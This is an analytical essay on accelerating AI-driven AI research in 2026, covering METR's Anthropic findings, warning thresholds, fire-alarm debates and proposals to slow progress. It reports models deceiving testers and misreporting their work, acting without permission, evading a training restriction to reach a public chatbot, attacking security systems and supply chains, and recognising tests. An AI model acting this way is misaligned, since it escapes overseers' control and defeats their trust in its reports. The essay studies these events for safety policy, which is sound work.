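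METR's researchers gave reasons why they could have erred in either direction, which are listed in uncutnews.ch's German translation of their summary, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. The index mostly covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look fast. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again very recently, and the index had sometimes understated how much the models' real-world effects were growing.

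Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports him saying that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". The worry about rivals is reasonable, but the removal leaves the public depending on METR's judgement, and even METR's staff disagreed about how to read the evidence.

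Without data on Anthropic's unreleased models, outsiders could not see the acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at the public models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from one step up with Mythos. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had finished training three of these models between July and October.

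### Twelve times, eight times, twice

The reported gains from using AI in AI research are smaller for measures closer to a company's goal of better models. In informal polls, Anthropic staff using its best internal model said they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were each producing eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. The pace of model improvement had only about doubled.

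Staff polls are the weakest of these measures. In a report on a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) noted that people had overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, casts doubt even on the earlier fourfold figure. Read literally, the figure means that Anthropic would do equally well with no AI if its staff got four hours' work done in every hour, including in meetings, which the author thought very unlikely.

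The polls may be more useful for detecting a change than for measuring its size. Staff reported roughly twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. If research effort had doubled while the index rose by fewer than about five points, the loop would have passed Cunningham and colleagues' 15% threshold. But research effort depends on chips as well as individual productivity, and METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

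Anthropic also estimated in September that Claude led 26% of its research in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, so the figure could contain errors that the models would not detect. If Claude's 26% took no time and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

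That extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than what Claude has already taken over. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. But the agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, 35% of jobs launching them and only 25% of jobs writing the code that runs finished models.

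Part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes. The ideas still came mostly from people. Researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some researchers working on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

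Use of the agents has grown much faster than their success rate. In June they still worked fewer hours than OpenAI's researchers. By mid-August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at list prices in August and $2,400 in October.

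Yet OpenAI's models have not improved much faster. On OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index, they had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 a year for the field since late 2024. The Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives both figures. OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher, whereas METR found a 90% speed-up at Anthropic.

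Part of the gap may come from the baselines. Anthropic was compared with its own past, which may have been slow, and OpenAI with the whole field. The effects may also be delayed, since researchers who got four times as much help in October can't have used much of it on a model released in November.

Some of the recent speed-up may not last. In July, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. A share cannot exceed 100%, so this growth must eventually stop. If Anthropic made a similar switch, some of its acceleration came from moving chips to a new use rather than from AI improving itself.

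### How much notice

The formula gives a rough way to estimate the time left from a measured speed-up. In a runaway, software's growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left, so it is twice as high with 12 months to go as with 24. If the growth rate doubled over the past year, and the loop alone caused the increase, one year is left. More generally, if the loop alone raised the growth rate by a factor of *m* in a year, the time left is 12 / (*m* − 1) months, whatever the value of *r*.

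| Growth rate compared with a year earlier | Time left if this is a runaway |
|---|---|
| 1.17 times (OpenAI's figure) | 70 months |
| 1.3 times (METR's low figure) | 40 months |
| 1.9 times (Anthropic's index) | 13 months |
| 3 times (METR's high figure) | 6 months |

These are not forecasts. Chips, staff and money all grew during the year, and both companies' figures compare averages over periods longer than a year. A one-off switch to using more agents would also speed up research without a runaway. Even assuming a runaway has begun, a team with eleven weeks of access to a company's private data could only place its end between six months and more than three years away.

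Developers would hardly be surprised that the loop exists. In 2025 OpenAI announced that it wanted an automated research intern by September 2026. It said that September that it had one, and it is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described three possible futures: the trend stalls, which the company thinks unlikely; AI makes research much more efficient while people keep choosing its direction, which is the path Anthropic sees itself on; or AI fully improves itself. In May 2026 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Researchers at these companies could not plausibly claim, like the researchers Vinge imagined, that they were just tweaking parameters.

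The speed of AI progress has already surprised people who study it closely. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, experts gave a 20% chance and superforecasters an 8% chance that growth in effective computing power (chips combined with better methods) would triple by 2029. METR's team had not expected Anthropic to be speeding up much, because ideas get harder to find and past progress had relied on more and more chips. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

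Anthropic's public assessments also lagged. In May, METR (2026) criticised the company's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. In August, Anthropic reported that AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR later compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and judged that the public one understated the acceleration. So the staff who measured progress probably knew more than the company published and had more notice than outsiders.

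Developers would find it even harder to predict where the loop ends. METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the eleven weeks, and it has little confidence in its final view. Software progress might reach its limit after three more doublings or after thirty.

The loop might also improve only some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to work best on tasks where AI can easily check its own results, such as programming and mathematics. Benchmark scores in those areas could rise sharply while AI remained poor at messier work, such as judging which research questions matter. But they also suggest that a system built only to raise benchmark scores might find a way for AI to learn new skills from very few examples while in use. Abilities that had lagged for years could then catch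 up quickly, and a company watching only its programming scores would get little warning.

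## Warning signs, tests and alarms

METR's staff had access to Anthropic's private data for eleven weeks and still disagreed about how to interpret it. Signs of a great change often stay open to dispute, so people have to decide what to do while they are unsure. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that people would mostly wait in the case of AI. He argued that AGI will have no "fire alarm", meaning no signal short of a working AGI that makes it common knowledge that the time to act has come. Common knowledge is something that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone else knows, and so on.

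### The smoke-filled room

The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published the experiment behind this argument in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let white smoke into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors told to ignore it.

In another version, three ordinary students sat together. In five of the eight groups, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. According to a psychology textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico, students who were alone noticed the smoke in about five seconds, while in groups it took more than twenty seconds on average for anyone to notice.

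Three people ought to do better than one. If each had the same 75% chance of reporting the smoke as a student alone, and decided independently, the chance that at least one would report it is

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98, or 98%.

Three of the eight groups (38%) reported it. Three people acting independently would report it that rarely only if each had about a 15% chance of doing so. Eight groups is a small sample, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large.

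Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky over something harmless. Each student tries to appear calm while checking the others, sees calm faces, and decides that nothing is wrong. A fire alarm ends this because everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it. Alarms are poor evidence of a fire, and Yudkowsky could not remember one that had been for a real fire. Smoke under a door should therefore worry people more, yet they hesitate over smoke and walk out when an alarm rings. He concluded that what feels like uncertainty about the danger is often worry about what other people will think.

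### Why he expected the signs to stay arguable

Researchers who said in 2017 that AGI was far away tended to give the same reasons. They did not know how to build it, their own work was painfully difficult, and the systems they worked with still seemed stupid. Yudkowsky replied that all of this would remain true until shortly before somebody succeeded.

The date of an invention depends on what the best-informed people know, but most people estimate it from what they know themselves. So a typical researcher who can't see how to build AGI has learned little about whether the leading team can. Yudkowsky cited Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi, who misjudged their own breakthroughs a few years before making them, and asked how anyone further from the work could have done better.

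The difficulty of today's work is also a poor guide to how close a singularity is, because tools improve. Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter how many years it takes before one graduate student can do in a week anything that the whole field can barely do with neural networks today. The most common answer was five years. Companies pay their best researchers to work on whatever is still hard, so those researchers will find their work hard every year, however close a singularity is.

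He also described a conference panel where most of the famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, only two of them answered. One suggested a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other suggested a high score on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can interpret, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." AI systems then got 50–60% of these right, and the panellist was confident that they would not reach 80–90% in two years. A few months later, a system reached about 70%, which did not disprove the forecast but closed about half of the gap. Yudkowsky thought that people who could rule out AGI for decades should have had plenty of two-year predictions ready.

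His last reason is that early successes are hard to interpret. People are unsure how much intelligence a task needs, so the first impressive things machines do tend to be those that need less than people thought. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned something about AI, but also that a program could play superb chess without anything like general intelligence. A sceptic can say the same about each new achievement and will often be right. Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go player in 2016, was a more worrying sign because its methods were more general. But he admitted that he could not show that AGI usually follows within ten years of such a program, because there is only one history to check.

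### Do alarms work like that?

Katja Grace said she agreed strongly with about half of Yudkowsky's essay, but that half did not include the idea of the fire alarm. In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021) noted that people often ignore real alarms. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, participants who sat with actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was ringing. When a Woolworths in Manchester caught fire in 1979, ten people died, all in the restaurant, where some diners had reportedly wanted to finish their meals. She thinks alarms help mainly because they wake people who are asleep and warn people who cannot see the fire, and because someone in authority has already ordered everyone to leave when the bell rings.

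She was not sure that embarrassment explained the experiment either. In an earlier study by the same psychologists, students heard someone in another room apparently having a seizure. They were much less likely to help if they thought others could hear it too, even though nobody could see what they did. The students who ignored the smoke said afterwards that they had not thought it was a fire. Several thought it was steam, and two guessed that it was a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Since the smoke was harmless, the calm groups could claim to have judged it correctly.

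Grace believes that concern usually builds in small steps. For example, someone asks whether anyone else can smell something, another person agrees, and a third goes to look. Each step makes the next less embarrassing. Worry about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, began with a few scientists and grew despite opposition until it led to the Asilomar conference of 1975. By her account, there was no single moment when everyone agreed. AGI would therefore not be unusual in lacking an alarm, because people have dealt with many dangers without one.

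This seems right about most dangers, but the process takes time. If each step takes a few months, there is time for many steps in a takeoff lasting several years but not for even one in a takeoff lasting a few weeks. Grace conceded that the process did not look obviously adequate to the challenge.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Events in 2026 tested Yudkowsky's thesis. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was a real risk that AI's abilities would then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. Because each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone together. The Decoder stressed that they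 were asking for the ability to slow down, not calling for a pause.

Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatures. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. According to a tally he quotes from the first evening, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Senior people were much more likely to sign.

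In one way this resembles the alarm that Yudkowsky ruled out. An AI researcher can now say fairly safely that a runaway may be near, because the boss says so too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes calls to slow down spreading from outside critics to the companies' own founders and chief scientists. Grace suggested in 2021 that a public warning from Stephen Hawking was more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was, because someone else had taken responsibility for judging the danger. In July, more than a thousand insiders took on that responsibility.

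But the statement did not produce general agreement that the danger was real. Two days later Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed it, was already defending it in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). He wrote that some people are determined to find ulterior motives in any such appeal, such as hyping the companies' products or winning favourable regulation. He suspected that these people were partly afraid, because it would be disturbing if the signers meant what they said.

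The signers also disagreed with one another. At OpenAI alone, Leo Gao thought the world was in a deadly race and had to coordinate to slow down, while Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. They could sign the same text because it did not specify how great the danger was. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, objected to this vagueness. He wrote that if experts disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation, officials would close it at once, and the engineers would not open their joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. Mowshowitz thought that stronger wording would have lost too many signatures.

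Yudkowsky also made a prediction that is harder to judge. He expected people's uncertainty about AGI to stay much the same until very near the end. He pictured sceptics in the last couple of years pointing out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a truly sensible conversation. AI systems now do both. Researchers' sense of difficulty has also started to change. When Geoff Penington of OpenAI signed the statement, he wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now half wished they were harder. If superhuman AI is still decades away, Yudkowsky was wrong, because the signs changed long before the end. If it arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project thinks likely, his prediction held, because 2026 was very near the end.

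He made one exception, for a working AGI, which he thought would be an unmistakable sign. That may have been too optimistic, because people who define AGI differently can disagree about whether it is already here. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the AGI claim attached to it drew most of the attention, according to The Next Web (2026), but forecasters went on arguing about when AGI would arrive.

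### Who acted, and why

OpenAI took the clearest action of the summer after an accident in which its models broke into Hugging Face. The company stopped its most advanced models from running in parts of its research system where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that it paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The company also put its largest planned run on hold. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

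The company said it was slowing down because of the break-in and because early tests suggested that its next model would be dangerously good at hacking. It did not mention the employees' statement. Anthropic had endorsed the statement too, but in mid-August it still insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed.

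In a letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three states' AI safety laws also called recent behaviour by AI agents "a warning shot to us all" and urged AI companies to work together.

None of this had slowed the field much by the autumn. OpenAI restarted its large run on 28 August, a month after the statement appeared. Over the same months, METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The statement made concern respectable, but a specific event and a specific test result stopped work at OpenAI. That supports Grace's further point that fire alarms do not occur in nature. Somebody has to build one and decide in advance what people must do when it rings.

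### Thresholds and margins

Grace advised choosing measurable benchmarks early, before anyone had a stake in the answer, and getting authorities to agree on the precautions that would follow. A university official writing a fire policy in a quiet office has no reason to feel embarrassed about being cautious. Another early reply to Yudkowsky observed that people leave when a fire alarm rings partly because schools have drilled them to since childhood.

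AI companies have something similar, called a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, named in advance, at which a developer has promised extra safeguards. OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking is "Critical". *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) says a model meets it if it can, without human help, find unknown security flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working attacks. A model also meets it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only the goal.

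On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra met this threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not satisfy stricter security rules. Astra scored 100% on an existing test, but the testers worried that it might have seen the material in training, so they made a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on the new test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser. On 1 September, after more than three weeks of testing, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold.

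If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion, it would have worked on Astra for 25 more days under weaker rules. Doubt was enough to trigger the precautions, so the staff did not have to agree that the danger was real before acting. This directly answers Yudkowsky's worry, at least within one company and for one kind of danger.

A threshold also needs a margin, because AI improves between tests and safeguards take time to build. Suppose a company tests its models every three months. It sets a warning level some way below the dangerous level, so that at the usual pace its models would need six months to get from one to the other. In the worst case, they pass the warning level the day after a test. The company finds out three months later and has three months left to prepare. If progress is *m* times as fast as usual, the time left in months is

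6/*m* − 3.

| Pace of progress | Time from warning level to danger | Time left to prepare, in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 6 months | 3 months |
| 1.3 times (METR's low figure for Anthropic) | 4.6 months | about 7 weeks |
| 1.9 times (Anthropic's index) | 3.2 months | about 5 days |
| 2 times | 3 months | none |
| 3 times (METR's high figure) | 2 months | none, and the danger began a month earlier |

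A margin meant to cover six months of progress covers only three when the pace doubles. In this example, the company would use up the margin before its next test without breaking any rule.

The company could instead test after each fixed amount of progress, for example whenever its effective computing power had doubled. The tests would then come closer together as progress sped up, but safeguards would still take as long to build. OpenAI took three weeks after its announcement to make its systems secure enough to restart its largest run, and some smaller runs were still on hold in September. If progress doubles in speed and preparation takes the same number of weeks, the company needs a margin twice as wide.

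Rules that governments might adopt have the same weakness. In June Amodei wrote that the risks were "clearly here" and proposed that governments regulate advanced AI much as they regulate aircraft. Anthropic (2026) proposed requiring developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks and use outside evaluators. Developers would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months, according to The Decoder, and report serious security incidents within 15 days. If AI progress doubled in pace, six months between reports would bring as much progress as a year did before.

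Aircraft inspectors also know what they are measuring. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a similar plan from OpenAI, found that most of what such a system would need did not yet exist, including measurement methods, defined thresholds and people to do the assessments. The gap is especially serious for a runaway in AI research, because nobody knows how much AI has to contribute to research before the process sustains itself, or therefore where to set the threshold.

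### The model that OpenAI shelved

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results. The model was due in October for use in ChatGPT and Codex, and OpenAI had designed it to do more complex work without human help. On 28 September its head of safety, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a system does what people intend.

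CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* describes a model that was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave false accounts of what it had or had not done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

A plausible cause of these faults is the model's greater persistence. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Jain said that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. A model that tries harder to finish a job is also more likely to go past what the user allowed. OpenAI had to balance persistence against restraint, and staff learned from the tests that the model had lost too much restraint.

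The warning came in time because OpenAI had not yet released the model to customers. Staff could also compare it with its predecessor, and Jain said it did worse on two safety evaluations. That comparison is much harder to dispute than a single score. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* called the cancellation a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. OpenAI cancelled the launch a day before its developer conference.

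This is good evidence that a company can act on a bad result, but weaker evidence that tests would warn developers of a runaway. The testers were looking for deception and overstepping, which they knew about from earlier models, in a system only one step beyond the last. Waiting was also easier for OpenAI because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

### What tests miss

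Testers find only the problems they look for. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face break-in. The test gave models very hard hacking exercises and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

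Yet in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra was more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out a different kind of unauthorised attack, on the software supply chain, which means tampering with programs that other people will install. Both results can be correct, because OpenAI had worked hardest on making Astra respect security restrictions and stay within its instructions, and had based its test on the previous accident. Tests can also miss abilities that people discover only after a model's release.

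Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is now weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

Checks before release don't cover a system that a company uses only internally, and such a system could start runaway progress in AI research. In August OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had not covered every training run and internal use in which models could operate tools. Since then it has required models to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them, according to OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. That requirement doesn't cover the training itself, when the model is still changing.

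On 20 September an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline got round a restriction during training and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, but staff took about another two and a half hours to stop the run. A month earlier, OpenAI had said that after a top-priority alert, staff should pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Unless this alert had a lower priority, staff took about five times as long as the rule allowed. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had added further precautions.

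## Planning for a change that cannot be dated

A company can stop a training run within hours of an alert, but a government usually needs a year or more to pass a new law or build up a new stock of medicines. Anyone planning for a runaway in AI research therefore has to decide how much to do before there is a clear sign of one, without knowing when it will start or how fast it will go.

### Prepare now or wait for a sign

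A small calculation shows what the choice depends on. It uses five quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the change comes within the period the planner cares about;
- *L*, the loss if it comes and nobody has prepared;
- *e*, the share of that loss that preparation would avert;
- *c*, the cost of preparing;
- *q*, the chance that, if the change is coming, a sign appears early enough for people to prepare after seeing it.

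A planner who prepares now always pays *c*, and still suffers the rest of the loss if the change comes. The expected cost is

*c* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*.

A planner who waits pays for preparation only if a sign appears, but suffers the whole loss if the change comes without one. The expected cost is

*pq*[*c* + (1 − *e*)*L*] + *p*(1 − *q*)*L*.

Preparing now is cheaper when

*p* × *e* × *L* × (1 − *q*) > *c* × (1 − *pq*).

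The left side is the loss that preparation would have prevented in cases where no sign comes in time. The right side is the money the planner can expect to save by waiting.

Suppose the chance of the change is 10%, the loss is 100, preparation averts a quarter of it, and preparing costs 1.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never prepare | 10 |
| Prepare now | 8.5 |
| Wait, if a sign would come in time 50% of the time | 8.8 |
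| Wait, if a sign would come in time 90% of the time | 7.8 |

The planner should prepare now if *q*, the chance that a sign comes in time, is 50%, and wait if it is 90%. The two choices are equally good at 62.5%. If the loss were 1,000, waiting would make sense only if *q* were at least 96%.

Two people who agree on everything else can rightly make opposite choices if they disagree about *q*. Yudkowsky's claim that AGI will have no fire alarm implies that *q* is low. But *q* also depends on what the planner wants to prepare. Six months' notice is enough to pause an experiment but far too little to pass a law or build a vaccine factory, so the slow preparations should start first.

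The calculation leaves out several things that can change the answer. For example, it assumes that rushed preparation works as well as early preparation. If rushed preparation averted only 10% of the loss, waiting would cost 9.2 even with a *q* of 90%, and preparing now would be better.

It also ignores false alarms. Suppose that when the change is not coming, a misleading sign still appears one time in five. A planner who waits would then sometimes prepare for nothing, which adds only about 0.2 to the cost. False alarms do more harm if they lead people to ignore the next sign. If people respond to only half of the real signs, a *q* of 90% falls to 45%, and preparing at the start becomes the better choice.

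Preparation can also go out of date, which favours waiting. Suppose the change is equally likely in each of the next ten years, and each round of preparation is useful for only two years. The planner then has to prepare about five times, and the expected cost of preparing now rises to about 12.3, more than the expected cost of doing nothing. Rules written around one generation of AI systems can go out of date this quickly, while an extra vaccine factory probably would not.

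### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in Birmingham, thought reliable warning signs usually come late. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) he described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can easily change its course, but they can't foresee its effects. Once they can see the effects, so many other things depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission from the early days of motoring, which thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

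In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives an example of the early half of the dilemma. He thinks calls to pause AI made little sense in 2023, because nobody had a good answer to "what would you do with the extra time?" Systems then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current systems misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, so he believes an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk.

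If he is right, the period when people know enough to act usefully has only just begun. The equivalent period for cars lasted decades, but in a runaway it might last months.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes a deeper tension between knowledge and control than Collingridge did. It cites a similar argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, which centres on uncertainty in managing fisheries and other natural resources. People often can't tell how much fishing a stock can bear until they have overfished it. Developers have the same difficulty with the feedback in AI research, since the clearest proof that it can sustain itself would be runaway progress.

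In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling review Collingridge's work in light of newer concerns about accountability and the role of experts. In AI, the experts who see the effects first mostly work for companies that profit from the technology, so the knowledge outsiders need may be private as well as late in coming.

Collingridge advised treating these as decisions made in ignorance and choosing options that are easy to correct. This works best when there is time between decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a Forethought essay, suggests that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, along with a rapid series of decisions that are hard to reverse.

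### Acting before the evidence is in

The fullest argument for preparing early came in September 2026 from 22 authors, including the neural-network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The Greek news site Infocom reported that they took part in a personal capacity and that OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta declined to comment.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that if AI did all the research and past rates of return held, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. They do not claim that a runaway is certain, and in two of the three fields they used for the estimate, the plausible range included values at which progress would fade instead.

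They argue for acting now because legal and physical safeguards can take years to set up, and progress during a runaway would outpace normal policymaking. AI could also speed up threats more than defences. It might help people design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while someone has to make the vaccine and give it to people one at a time.

They set policymakers three priorities. One is to find out how far companies have automated AI research, and for this they suggest giving governments and outside auditors standard figures, such as the share of research contributions that come from AI, how fast methods are improving, and how companies divide their spending among people, experiments and AI researchers. Companies use their newest systems internally first, and existing reporting rules either don't properly cover this use or don't specify what to report.

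Another priority is to develop ways to steer and slow runaway AI progress. Policymakers could limit how much AI's abilities may increase in a given period, and agree with data centres on how to pause particular research work. They could also require companies to run automated research on networks cut off from the internet. Countries could share incident reports, run war games, and fund ways to check whether others are keeping to an agreement.

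The remaining priority is to prepare society to adapt. Proposals include emergency plans for several kinds of crisis, medical defences against engineered diseases, limits on how governments use AI, and giving citizens AI tools good enough to detect and contest the misuse of AI.

Many of these measures would be useful whether the change came in 2027 or 2047. A defence against engineered diseases would also help in an ordinary epidemic, and reporting requirements raise *q* for everyone else. But few are free, and some could do harm. Collingridge's royal commission might have made strict rules about dust. Chan and colleagues themselves warn that a badly written power to slow research could let a government hold back every company except the one it favours.

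Politicians also have to agree to prepare. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (September 2026) described the industry's warnings as meeting political intransigence in Washington. According to Infocom, President Trump told the United Nations that the US would reject any globalist plan to control AI.

### Agreeing on triggers in advance

Chan and colleagues want people to prepare early and activate those preparations as evidence emerges. This limits disruption, because the most disruptive steps happen only if they are needed. Companies already use capability thresholds this way.

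A trigger needs a definition, though, and Chan and colleagues admit that the start of an intelligence explosion still needs a precise one. Whoever measures it also has to be hard to fool. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He writes that Anthropic already has one safety framework to satisfy California's law and another that it treats as the real one. Evaluators working inside the companies might help, but he thinks the companies have so far given them less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

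Amodei wrote in November that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He did not name an observation that would change his mind. Mowshowitz saw no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice in time.

Governments may also respond too slowly to a clear trigger. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If a legislature starts debating only when the trigger is met, a fast runaway could be over before it votes. It could authorise the response in advance, but officials would then hold a strong power and have to use it on disputed evidence. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks that contested judgements about blocking a model are probably unavoidable for now. He still wants governments to have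 the power, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own.

### Slowing down to buy notice

On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a law to slow any runaway. It had five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and general limits on the pace of the most advanced systems. For the speed limit, he suggested that companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger new model to improve the abilities of future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

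The wait would delay research by less than its full length, because staff would keep working with the previous model. For example, if each new model let a company do research 1.3 times as fast as the last one did, staff using the old model during a 75-day wait would do about 58 days' worth of the work they would have done with the new one. The company would lose about 17 days per generation of models, or about 69 days over four generations.

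In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives estimates of the same order from the AI Futures Project's model. He assumed, generously, that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Under those assumptions, the rule would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. In September Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. The agency could lengthen the wait, and Amodei's other proposals might add some time, but a 60- to 90-day wait by itself would fall far short of what he hoped for.

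Anthropic's own commitment is smaller. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and that it delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic always kept to it, would push the two milestones back by about two and four weeks. The six-week training delay would push back dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low.

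How much a pause is worth depends on what people do during it. The training postponement achieved almost nothing as a delay, but Amodei said it freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in the company's systems.

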